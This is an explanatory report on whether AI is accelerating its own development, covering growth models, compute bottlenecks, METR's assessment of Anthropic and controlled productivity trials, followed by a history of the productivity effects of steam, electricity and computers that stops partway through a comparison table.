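Progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up at all. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work. None of them, including the two that lead the ECI, met the standard it expects of an employee. This is evidence of how good the models are, not of how fast they are improving. To find out whether progress on such work sped up in 2024, researchers would need results on the same tasks from models released before and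 after that year, and the long-running measures include very little work of this kind.

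## Is AI now speeding up its own development?

AI is very probably speeding up AI research, but nobody has shown that the effect is self-reinforcing. In November 2026 METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, and attributed most of the change to AI. Critics reply that Anthropic also had far more computing power for research and was catching up with its rivals. The few controlled studies have found much smaller gains, though they used older models.

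### A loop that can grow or fade

In the mid-1960s the mathematician Irving John Good argued that a machine more intelligent than people could design even better machines. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues describe how this could lead to an "intelligence explosion", in which each generation of AI builds a more capable one. They note that Anthropic and OpenAI both plan to use their models to develop the next ones.

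Such a loop can exist without AI replacing researchers. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, by a writer who works at OpenAI, gives the example of Iron Age smiths using iron to make more iron, and calls this weak recursion. Strong recursion would mean that a technology plans and builds its own successor, which has never happened.

Whether the loop speeds up depends on how fast improvements get harder to find. The simplest model is:

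growth rate of A = R^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is the level of the technology, such as the efficiency of AI methods, and R is research effort. The constant λ is the percentage by which the growth rate rises when research effort rises by 1%. It is below 1 if researchers get in each other's way or duplicate work. The constant β measures how much harder the next improvement becomes as the technology advances.

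If people do all the research and their number stays the same, growth slows as A rises. But suppose AI does the research, and methods that are twice as efficient let the same chips do twice as much of it. R is then proportional to A, and the growth rate varies as A^(λ−β). It rises if λ/β is above 1 and falls if λ/β is below 1. Suppose the first doubling of A takes 12 months:

| | λ = 1, β = 0.8 | λ = 0.8, β = 1 |
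|---|---|---|
| λ/β | 1.25 | 0.8 |
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second doubling | 10.4 months | 13.8 months |
| Third doubling | 9.1 months | 15.8 months |
| Growth rate after three doublings | 1.5 times the original | 0.66 times the original |

In the first case each doubling raises the growth rate by 15%, and infinitely many doublings would take less than eight years. This is hyperbolic growth, so the model must fail before then. In the second case the technology keeps improving forever, but more and more slowly.

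AI can speed up research even if the ratio is below 1. If AI suddenly triples research effort, the growth rate jumps at once, whatever the ratio is. The ratio determines whether the growth rate then keeps climbing or drifts back down. A laboratory could therefore double its pace with AI's help and still be in the second column. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham of METR have built several models of this kind with seven other economists to forecast whether growth in AI abilities will accelerate (METR, 2026).

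### How quickly do ideas get harder to find?

The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured this for many industries in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). Keeping up Moore's law took about 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in the early 1970s. Over those 43 years the number of transistors on a chip, doubling every two years, rose about 3 million-fold. The growth rate stayed constant, so in the model the increase in R^λ must have exactly offset the increase in A^β. That gives:

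λ/β = ln(3,000,000) / ln(18) ≈ 5

For the US economy as a whole, their results imply a ratio of only about a third. Research effort has risen more than 20-fold since the 1930s without raising productivity growth. The ratio can therefore differ more than tenfold between fields, so figures for chips or for the economy are weak evidence about the ratio for AI methods.

Estimates for software are closer to 1. In *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho put the ratio a little below 1 for the chess program Stockfish and above 1 for some other kinds of software, with wide margins of error. Naam is much more pessimistic. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he calculates from current data that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He still expects rapid progress and accepts that forecasters have often underestimated AI.

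These estimates are fragile because staff, computing power and methods have all grown together. If better methods came mainly from larger experiments, an analyst who counts only researchers will credit them with too much of the progress and overestimate λ. The estimates of algorithmic progress used in the ratio also differ several-fold.

### When experiments run short of chips

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Even a million AI researchers might achieve little if they had to share the same chips. How much this matters depends on how easily extra thought can replace experiments, which economists call the elasticity of substitution.

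Suppose thinking and computing are equally important and the supply of computing stays fixed. A standard formula then gives the pace of research as research labour grows:

| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times the pace | 2 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 times | 30 times | No limit |

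With an elasticity of 0.5, the feedback loop stops almost immediately, because even an unlimited number of AI researchers could at most double the pace. A shortage of chips slows progress only modestly if the elasticity is 2.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Labour could readily replace computing in the basic version of their model, but not in the version that allows for the growing size of the best AI models.

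The disagreement depends on how large an experiment has to be. If researchers can learn what they need from small models, better methods reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. If they have to test ideas on models close to the largest, each generation of experiments needs more computing power than the last. Gundlach and colleagues found that the most valuable inventions help mainly at large scale, which suggests that experiments have to be large, but data from four companies over ten years are not enough to settle the question.

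Even the middle row of the table can be enough to stop the acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research uses a version of it in which labour counts slightly more than computing:

pace of software progress = labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45

If AI supplies the labour and computing stays fixed, the pace rises only in proportion to the amount of AI labour raised to the power 0.55. In the first column of the earlier table, λ would fall from 1 to 0.55 while β stayed at 0.8. Each doubling would then take 19% more time than the one before, instead of 13% less. A company would have to keep adding chips to avoid slowing down.

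### METR's investigation at Anthropic

The best evidence from inside a company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked with Anthropic's data from 12 August to 29 October. According to Mowshowitz, they could see benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and efficiency, staff numbers, the amount of code written, and spending on AI agents. They also held about 15 interviews and met often with two Anthropic researchers who study the question.

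The main measure was the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes its unreleased models. METR estimates that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Based on this and other evidence, some of it not public, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

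The result depends partly on unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that Anthropic had given a figure of 1.7 in its documentation for Haiku 5.5, and that METR's is higher because it added newer models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of the unreleased models finished training between July and October 2026. Mowshowitz accepts that someone looking only at public models could argue for a single jump, at the model Mythos, with no other change of pace, but he thinks the unreleased models rule that out.

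METR estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, though this figure is very uncertain. If the pace had risen from 1 to 2, for example, it would have reached only about 1.2 without AI. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part when the speed-up began in late 2025, and that AI's share has grown since. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up.

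Most of the contribution comes from AI that assists people, and little from AI that works alone. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, agreed with many of the findings. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes his statement that AI is speeding up research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much".

Anthropic's staff gave far higher figures in informal Slack polls. Those who used the best internal model said, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive, double the gain they had reported from Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because a gain in one person's speed is not the same as a gain in the company's. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised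 a survey of the company's staff for its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

The report's greatest weakness is that others can't check it. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. McCandlish defends the removals, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. METR admits that much of the removed evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that the public has to rely on METR's judgment more than they should have to.

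There are some reasons to trust that judgment. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR takes no payment from the companies it works with, though they give it free access to their models. METR also criticised its host, Anthropic, concluding that the company's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration. And METR had not expected a large speed-up, because progress depends so much on computing power and each improvement tends to be harder than the last.

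### A slow baseline and a race to catch up

A growth rate can double because the recent rate is high or because the earlier one was low. METR lists an unusually slow start at Anthropic as one reason its own estimate could be too high. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam accepts that Anthropic sped up but thinks much of the gain came from catching up with the leaders.

A made-up example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose the best score in the industry always rises by 15 points a year. A company matches that score in March 2024, falls 4 points behind by October 2025, and catches up over the next year. Its own rate rises from 12.5 points a year to 19, a 1.5-fold speed-up, even though the industry's pace stays the same.

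Anthropic's history looks somewhat like this. Its models led the ECI for parts of 2024, before OpenAI's reasoning models overtook them. In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the top score. Meanwhile, the best public ECI score rose at a steady rate, with no sign that the industry's pace had doubled.

But catching up can't explain everything, because the effect ends once a company has caught up, and Anthropic had done so by the summer of 2026. If its unreleased models from August to October kept improving at the higher rate, as METR's estimate suggests, something else must be causing the improvement. The test would be whether the higher rate lasts through 2027, since a few models finished within months of each other are not enough evidence that it will.

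The AECI also consists mostly of tasks that a computer can grade, so it could overstate the improvement in AI generally. METR notes that it could also understate it, because AECI scores have sometimes risen more slowly than the models' effects on real work. METR also saw signs that some growth rates had increased further in recent months.

### More computing for research

METR ruled out the computing used to train the final models as the cause. Laboratories also use chips for experiments and for running the AI agents that write code and analyse results. *Iron Makes Iron* points out that every leading laboratory has enormously increased its computing for these purposes since METR's baseline period.

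The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano have examined this explanation and, according to Naam, found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to account for much of Anthropic's acceleration. Their analysis challenges METR's 80% figure but doesn't establish how much of the improvement came from AI.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more computing, because ideas must be tested to be useful. Once he accounts for this, his estimate of AI's share of the acceleration falls below half.

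Greenblatt's equation shows roughly why. Suppose AI made Anthropic's labour twice as productive, and Anthropic doubled its research computing to match. The pace would double (2^0.55 × 2^0.45 = 2). On a logarithmic scale, 55% of that gain comes from labour and 45% from computing. If METR's 80% covers both labour and computing, AI's direct share is 0.55 × 80%, or 44%.

METR and Tadepalli may disagree more about what counts as AI's contribution than about what happened. If Anthropic bought the extra computing because AI had made its researchers faster, AI indirectly caused that part of the speed-up too. The difference still matters for the future, because AI labour can grow as fast as models improve, whereas chips cost money and take time to make. If almost half of the speed-up depends on chips, it can't compound faster than the supply of chips allows.

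METR looked for limits of this kind in methods, computing and data, and found no evidence of one that would stop progress in the next 12 months. It isn't confident in this conclusion, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation. Anthropic removed the detailed analysis from the public report.

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated" progress. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the threshold has two parts. First, AI abilities must be improving, or Anthropic must expect them to improve, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. Second, it must be plausible that AI caused the change, rather than faster growth in computing or other inputs. A few days before METR's report, Anthropic said in a filing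 for its stock market listing that it might meet this definition "imminently".

Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the report, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. That reading is reasonable but uncertain. The AECI estimate is slightly below 2, with a wide range on either side. The policy also compares the present with the fastest earlier period, so an unusually slow baseline would make the threshold look closer than it is. If Tadepalli is right about research computing, the second part is also in doubt.

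She adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. In the model, that extrapolation assumes that λ/β is well above 1 and that chips do not become the limit. METR's report can't confirm either assumption, because a single doubling of the pace fits both columns of the table. McCandlish said on 5 November that Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stands relative to the threshold.

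### Why a faster researcher doesn't make an equally fast laboratory

Claims about how much AI speeds up research range from a few per cent to 12-fold. Much of the disagreement arises because some figures are for single tasks and others are for whole companies, and the speed-up shrinks at each step from the task to the company.

Suppose AI makes a researcher 10 times as fast at 60% of the job, such as writing code, and doesn't help with the rest. Work that used to take 100 hours now takes 6 + 40 = 46 hours, so the researcher is 2.2 times as fast. If everyone at the laboratory speeds up by that much but research computing doesn't grow, Greenblatt's equation gives 2.2^0.55, or about 1.5 times the pace of software progress. Models also improve because training runs get larger, and faster researchers don't speed up that growth. If training compute grows 5-fold a year and methods normally improve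 3-fold, the overall pace of improvement rises by only about a fifth.

The amount of code is an even less direct measure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each contributed 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before AI wrote much of it. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) argues that the figure still implies a large gain. If each line is as useful as before, the researchers are more than twice as productive under every standard economic model he tried.

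Producing eight times as much code may only double researchers' total output. Suppose coding is a third of the job and each line now takes an eighth of the time. In the most common economic model, researchers keep spending a third of their time on coding and produce 8 times as much code. Their total output is multiplied by the cube root of 8, which is 2. Kwa's assumption about quality is questionable, since AI can write long code and people may ask for programs they would never have written themselves. He notes that some of his colleagues at METR disagree with him.

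Anthropic had earlier reported a fourfold gain in productivity from Mythos. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a literal fourfold gain would mean that Anthropic valued having its AI the same as having staff who did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast without AI. Redwood Research considers that very unlikely. By Greenblatt's equation, such a gain would more than double the pace of software progress, even without extra computing.

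OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, a question that is harder to answer carelessly. It reports that the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. If a team with agents and 60% of its people is as good as a full team without agents, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. The answer about computing implies a multiple of only 1.3 under Greenblatt's equation. These are opinions too, and people may be reluctant to give up colleagues, but both estimates are far below 12. They are consistent with OpenAI's finding that agents still fail at more than half of two-to-four-hour research tasks.

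The same calculation also works backwards from METR's result. If training compute keeps growing 5-fold a year and the overall pace doubles, methods have to improve 45-fold a year instead of 3-fold, which is about 3.5 times as fast on a logarithmic scale. Without more computing power for research, labour would have to be nearly 10 times as productive to achieve this. With Epoch AI's higher estimate of 10-fold yearly progress in methods as the starting point, labour would still have to be about six times as productive.

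Only the Slack polls support gains that large. So if Anthropic's pace has really doubled, extra computing for research probably caused much of the increase. Otherwise, catching up and easily graded tests have inflated the measurement. Tadepalli's estimate that AI directly accounts for less than half of the speed-up fits the other evidence better than METR's 80%, although METR has seen data that its critics have not.

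### Trials with and without AI

The most reliable way to measure a speed-up is to randomly assign tasks to be done with or without AI. METR did this in early 2025 with 16 experienced programmers and 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer, but the programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster. They didn't notice the time they spent checking and correcting the AI's work, which is a good reason to distrust the polls at Anthropic.

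That result describes tools that are now long out of date. METR (2026) repeated the experiment with the models of late 2025. Programmers from the first study took 18% less time with AI, which makes them about 1.2 times as fast, and new recruits took 4% less. The uncertainty ranges run from 38% less time to 9% more for the first group and from 15% less to 9% more for the second, so both results are consistent with no effect.

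The trial had become hard to run because the programmers who gained the most from AI were the least willing to work without it. They stayed away or kept the tasks best suited to AI out of the experiment. METR concludes that AI probably sped up open-source programmers by late 2025, and that the real effect could be much larger than it measured. The change within a year from slowing programmers down to speeding them up is clearer than the size of either effect.

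### The price of a one per cent improvement

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. The hardware is also fixed, so every gain comes from better methods. Between May 2024 and early 2026, volunteers cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes, in 82 recorded steps. The contest is one of the few places where outsiders can watch AI research and compare how well people and machines do it.

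The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR used the contest to measure the expenditure horizons of AI agents, meaning the largest budgets at which they still match people. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and had an AI model estimate the work behind each step. Both approaches gave about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed, most of it spent on ideas that failed. At $150 an hour, that is roughly $2,500 per 1%, though METR calls the figure very uncertain.

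Six AI models then started from the March 2026 record, each with up to $10,000 per attempt for running costs and experiments. The apparent gains by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be random variation between runs. GPT-5.5 made the program about 1% faster, and Claude Opus 4.8 made it about 1.5% faster. The estimated horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300.

A person with $10,000 would have been expected to gain about 4%. The best agents were therefore worth using for small, cheap improvements, but people did better when the budget was larger. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the AI's ideas were, in principle, good enough to include, although many weren't very original. He praised one clever low-level change by GPT-5.5.

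Volunteers had already found the easy gains by March 2026, so this was a hard test for the agents. In other ways the task was ideal, because it had a clear goal and a computer can measure the result in two minutes. Choosing which research to pursue has neither advantage. The models that made real progress were less than a year newer than the ones that made none. Anthropic's researchers now work with models newer than any that METR tested.

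## How fast were earlier industrial revolutions, and what made them revolutions?

Britain's Industrial Revolution was slow by modern standards. Output per worker rose only about 16% in the fifty years after 1770, and steam power added almost nothing to national growth before the 1830s. Electricity and computers raised productivity sooner after their invention, but both still took decades. The British case counts as a revolution mainly because, unlike in earlier economies, growth continued and later sped up while the population was rising fast.

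### From a sudden take-off to a slow climb

In 1960 the economist Walt Rostow popularised the idea of a "take-off", a jump in growth within two or three decades at the end of the eighteenth century. Two years later, Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole published estimates of British national income that seemed to fit this idea. They estimated that output per worker grew 1.3% a year between 1800 and 1830, fast enough to double in 54 years.

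Deane and Cole's estimate of growth was much too high. Nicholas Crafts (2019), in *The Sources of British Economic Growth since the Industrial Revolution*, explains that they took incomes in money terms for a few benchmark years and adjusted them with an unsuitable price index. Knick Harley, in *British Industrialization Before 1841*, had found that industry grew about a third more slowly than the accepted estimates. This implies that industrial output in the mid-eighteenth century was nearly twice what historians had assumed, so less of the later output came from growth after that date. Crafts and Harley (1992), in *Output growth and the British industrial revolution*, restated the case for slow growth after other historians had attacked it.

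Later work supports them. In *British Economic Growth, 1270–1870*, Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues (2010) rebuilt the national accounts year by year from what the economy produced. They found that British income per head grew 0.48% a year from 1700 to 1870, fast enough to double in about 145 years, compared with 0.20% a year in England from 1270 to 1700.

The growth rate also changed very little during the eighteenth century. *The Quest for the Industrial Revolution* quotes Crafts's estimates that growth per person was 0.31% a year in 1700–60 and 0.35% in 1780–1801. *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth* (Crafts and Mills, 2016) tested for breaks in the long-run trend and found no trend growth per person before the 1660s, then two accelerations, one before the Industrial Revolution and one after it.

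### How growth accounting works

An economy can produce more because it has more machines and buildings, because it has more workers, or because it gets more out of both. Growth accounting separates these. In the version that Crafts (2003) uses in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, the formula for Britain is:

output growth = 0.4 × capital growth + 0.6 × labour growth + TFP growth

The weights are rough shares of national income, with 40% going to the owners of capital and 60% to workers. The method assumes that markets are competitive, so each input earns what it adds to output. Growth in total factor productivity (TFP) is the output growth that remains after subtracting the weighted growth of the inputs.

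Between 1780 and 1831, for example, output grew 1.7% a year. Capital grew 1.5% a year, which accounts for 0.6 percentage points of that growth, and the workforce grew about 1.3%, which accounts for another 0.8. The remaining 0.3 points are TFP growth.

| | 1760–80 | 1780–1831 | 1831–73 | 1873–99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output growth (% a year) | 0.6 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| Points from capital | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
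| Points from labour | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Points from TFP | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Around 1980, historians believed that total factor productivity (TFP) had grown 1.3% a year between 1800 and 1830. With the newest data, Crafts estimates 0.19%. TFP is calculated as a remainder, so any error in the other figures affects it, and Crafts warns that the estimates of hours worked are not very reliable.

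There is a way to check it with different evidence. Everything an economy produces becomes somebody's wages, profits or rent. If output grows faster than the inputs, then the average payment to those inputs has to rise at the same rate:

TFP growth = weighted average growth of real wages, profit rates and rents

*Factor prices and productivity growth during the British Industrial Revolution* applies this method to 1770–1860 and also finds slow productivity growth, with a modest acceleration after 1800. In a later paper, *Productivity Growth during the British Industrial Revolution*, Crafts concludes that output per industrial worker grew slightly faster than the revisionists of the 1980s believed, though still more slowly than in the older accounts.

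### Why such slow growth still counts

A national average can hide rapid change in a few industries. Total factor productivity in cotton textiles grew about 2% a year between 1830 and 1860, but cotton was only about a tenth of the economy, so it added 0.2 percentage points to national growth. In the eighteenth century, the fast-changing industries were even smaller.

Population growth is a bigger part of the answer. The population grew 0.36% a year from 1700 to 1770 and then 1.13% a year until 1820. In a mostly agricultural economy, wages tend to fall as the population grows, because more people have to live off the same land. *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020) reports that pre-industrial Britain could support population growth of just under 0.5% a year without a fall in wages. By 1820 there were about 35% more people than growth at that rate would have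 produced, which in earlier times would have cut real wages by about a quarter. Instead, real wages rose by 12%, which left them about 50% higher than they would have been under the earlier pattern.

Growth also lasted, whereas in earlier centuries it had come in bursts, the strongest during the Black Death and in the late seventeenth century. After 1780 it continued, then rose further. Output grew no faster than 2.4% a year in any period in the table, yet it was about seven times as large in 1873 as in 1760. In *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution*, Crafts (2004) attributes all of the acceleration in output per worker to new technology, including the machines that embodied it.

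Economic historians still dispute whether workers got a fair share. Robert Allen called the early nineteenth century "Engels' pause", because wages seemed to stagnate while profits soared. Carl Frey, citing Allen, reports that output per worker rose 46% between 1780 and 1840 while real wages rose 12%. Crafts puts the rise in output per worker at 38% and finds that labour's share of national income was slightly higher in 1860 than in 1800. Allen had compared wages with the cost of living, but the prices of goods British workers made, such as cotton cloth, were falling relative to the prices of goods they bought. Employers therefore paid out about the same share of their revenue in wages, even when those wages bought little more food.

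### Steam's small and late contribution

To measure the effect of one technology, Crafts adds up two parts:

contribution = share of income earned by steam capital × growth of steam power per worker + yearly saving from cheaper steam power

From 1870 to 1910, stationary steam engines earned 2.2% of Britain's national income, and horsepower per worker grew 3.9% a year. Multiplying these gives 0.09 percentage points of growth a year. The yearly cost of one horsepower also fell, from £7.90 to £4.00 in 1900 prices. Britain had 9.66 million steam horsepower in 1910, so the saving was worth about £38 million a year, or 1.84% of national output. Spread over forty years, that adds another 0.05 percentage points a year.

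Doing the same for railways, which ran entirely on steam, gives these totals:

| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | Steam's total contribution (points a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | | 0.01 |
| 1800–30 | 0.02 | | 0.02 |
| 1830–50 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–70 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, but its largest effect came 80 to 100 years later. The historian Nick von Tunzelmann estimated that British national income in 1800 would have been only about 0.1% lower without Watt's engine.

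Steam power spread slowly, mainly because water power was often cheaper. Steam drew level with water only in 1830, when each supplied 160,000 horsepower and steam engines made up about 1.5% of Britain's capital stock. In a Lancashire textile mill, a horsepower of steam cost £20.40 a year in both 1800 and 1830. Engineers knew that high-pressure engines burned much less coal, but those engines needed stronger boilers, which became practical for textile mills only in the 1840s. The cost then fell to £8 by 1870 and £4 by 1910. Even in 1870, mining and cotton used almost half of all steam power, while farms and most services used hardly any.

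Growth accounting probably understates steam's importance, because it leaves out whatever steam made possible in other industries. Crafts (2001), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, estimates that this omission adds up to at most 0.22 percentage points a year for 1780 to 1860, even if steam caused all the TFP growth in cotton, wool and iron. It certainly didn't cause all of it, since inventors developed the famous textile machines of the eighteenth century for other sources of power. The missing effects were probably larger after 1850, when smoother-running engines suited bigger factories and steamships made trade cheaper. Including them would increase steam's estimated contribution and place more of it after 1850.

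The method can also overstate steam's contribution. It counts everything that steam capital earned, but without steam, investors would have put at least some of that capital into water wheels or canals.

### Why factories had to be rebuilt for electricity

Thomas Edison began to sell electricity in 1882, and American factories started using electric motors the following year. At the end of the century, the technology was still rare. The economist Paul David (1990) notes in *The Dynamo and the Computer* that 3% of American homes had electric light in 1899. Devine, in *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*, gives the share of factory machinery that ran on electric motors:

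| Year | Share of power for driving machines |
|---|---|
| 1889 | Under 1% |
| 1899 | 5% |
| 1909 | 25% |
| 1919 | 53% |
| 1929 | 78% |

In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned iron shafts that ran the length of every ceiling, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. Managers had to arrange machines in rows under the shafts, even if the work called for a different order. The shafts turned all day even if only a few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop the whole factory.

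The first factories to electrify replaced the steam engine with a big motor and kept the shafts and belts. In the 1890s some began to divide their machines into groups and give each group a smaller motor and a short shaft. The bigger change was "unit drive", in which every machine had its own motor. Without heavy overhead shafts, a factory could be a light, single-storey building, with its machines arranged in the order that materials moved through them. Managers could also alter one department without stopping the others.

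These gains required a new building, and few owners wanted to scrap a working factory. Power was also expensive until large regional power stations brought the price down after about 1914. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, show that productivity growth jumped once firms began to build new plants. TFP in American manufacturing had grown less than 1% a year for about thirty years, but it grew more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929, and growth picked up in 13 of 14 major industry groups. In Devine's figures, output per hour of work rose 72% over those ten years, and output per unit of capital rose 52% after falling by half over the previous forty years.

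Electricity was only one cause of productivity growth in American manufacturing. War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and by the early 1920s real hourly wages in industry were 50% to 70% higher than a decade before. This gave employers a strong reason to use labour better, and Henry Ford had shown them how to run an assembly line. British factories were about as electrified as American ones by the end of the 1930s, but TFP in British manufacturing grew only 1.9% a year from 1924 to 1937. David and Wright think American firms gained more partly because they had more experience with high wages and could hire many more workers with a secondary education.

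Crafts estimates that electricity added 0.98 percentage points a year to US growth in the 1920s. About 0.7 points of this comes from a single statistical comparison, which found that total factor productivity growth sped up most in the industries that adopted unit drive most widely. If those industries were also modernising for other reasons, the estimate is too high. Without that part, electricity's contribution would be about 0.3 points, less than steam's at its peak.

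### Computers and the Solow paradox

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." US productivity growth had slowed in the early 1970s and stayed low while businesses bought millions of computers. David replied that someone in 1900 could have said the same about electric dynamos, and that firms might again need decades to reorganise.

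Crafts thinks the paradox came mostly from unrealistic expectations. The stock of computer hardware in the US grew 28.8% a year between 1974 and 1990, but hardware earned only 1% of national income. Multiplying the two gives a contribution to growth of 0.29 percentage points a year. Software, communications equipment and better manufacturing of computers raise the total to 0.69 points. That is more than steam ever contributed, even though computers were still a small part of the economy. Part of the difference comes from better statistics, since the US government adjusts computer prices for quality and nobody has done this for steam engines. But removing that adjustment would lower the total by less than 0.2 points.

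The gains Solow had looked for then arrived. Crafts estimates that computing and communications added 0.79 percentage points a year to growth in 1991–95 and 1.86 points in 1996–2000. Output per hour in American business grew about 3% a year from 1995 to 2004, roughly twice as fast as in the two decades before.

After 2004 it fell back to about 1.5% a year. The slowdown began before the financial crisis of 2008, so the crisis can't have started it. John Fernald, an economist who studied the slowdown industry by industry, found that it was concentrated in industries that make information technology or use it heavily. This suggests that computers and the internet allowed a large but temporary round of improvements.

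Hardly anyone predicted this. In *General Purpose Technologies* (2005), Jovanovic and Rousseau were optimistic about the new century because computer use was still spreading and prices were still falling. They had earlier forecast that growth would be faster in the first half of the century than in the 1950s and 1960s. Robert Gordon, who argued that computers did not measure up to electricity, was closer to the truth for the years after 2004. David and Wright had warned against this kind of forecast in 1999. They thought the history of electricity could show why computers were slow to affect productivity, but could not show that a surge had to follow or how long it would last.

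### What counts as a general-purpose technology?

The usual criteria for a general-purpose technology come from Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg's *General Purpose Technologies: "Engines of Growth?"*. The technology has to spread widely, keep improving, and make research more productive in the industries that use it. The third criterion matters because it creates a feedback loop. Cheap electric motors led engineers to design better machine tools and factories, which gave people more reasons to improve motors and power stations.

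Jovanovic and Rousseau tried to measure the three properties for electricity and computers. They found that electricity spread more widely and evenly across industries, while computers improved faster and led to a much larger rise in patents. But they point out that most technologies have all three properties to some extent, so general-purpose technologies differ from others only in degree, and where to draw the line is a choice.

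Scholars differ widely on which technologies to count. Richard Lipsey and two colleagues include the waterwheel, the laser, the internet and even the factory system. Nathan Rosenberg adds chemical engineering. David and Wright worry that history may be too short for so many revolutions. Yet they could have counted the assembly line and automated materials handling separately, and they say they group them under electricity partly for simplicity.

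Some economists attribute long swings in growth to the arrival and exhaustion of such technologies. They often cite late Victorian Britain, where the gains from steam were fading and those from electricity were still to come, but steam accounts for only about a fifth of the slowdown there. Growth in output per hour fell from 2.06% a year in 1856–73 to 1.18% in 1873–99, a drop of 0.88 points, while steam's contribution fell by 0.17 points between 1850–70 and 1870–1910.

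Carlota Perez offers the best-known sequence in *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002). She counts five revolutions, each a cluster of related industries:

| Start | Main technologies |
|---|---|
| 1771 | Mechanised cotton mills and canals |
| 1829 | Steam and railways |
| 1875 | Steel, electricity and heavy engineering |
| 1908 | Oil, cars and mass production |
| 1971 | Computers and telecommunications |

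In her account, each revolution begins with an "installation" period. Investors fund the new industries, cautiously at first and then in a frenzy, until there are far more railways or cables than customers yet need. After a crash, governments and firms adapt their rules and habits. In the "deployment" period, the technology then spreads through the whole economy, using the infrastructure built during the bubble.

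Railways fit Perez's theory well, since Britain's railway mania collapsed in the late 1840s and steam made its largest contribution between 1850 and 1870. Electricity fits badly, because Perez ends its deployment period around the First World War, but the great gains in American factories came in the 1920s. Computing is a doubtful fit too. Under the theory, the dot-com crash of 2000 should have led to a long period of broad growth, but productivity growth slowed from 2004. Perez has since argued that the crashes of 2000 and 2008 belong to one long turning point. That may be right, but the theory is hard to prove wrong with five cases and such flexible dates.

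The link between new technology and finance is better established than her timetable. Jovanovic and Rousseau found that the value of companies joining the US stock market, as a share of the market's total value, surged between 1895 and 1929 and again after 1977. These periods closely match the spread of electricity and computers.

### Faster technology, but not proportionally faster growth

The three cases allow a rough comparison between how quickly a technology improved and how much it added to the economy:

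| | Steam (Britain) | Electricity (US) | Computing (US) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average fall in real price | About 2% a year, 1760–1910 | About 2% a year, 1903–2000 | About 21% a year, 1960–99 |
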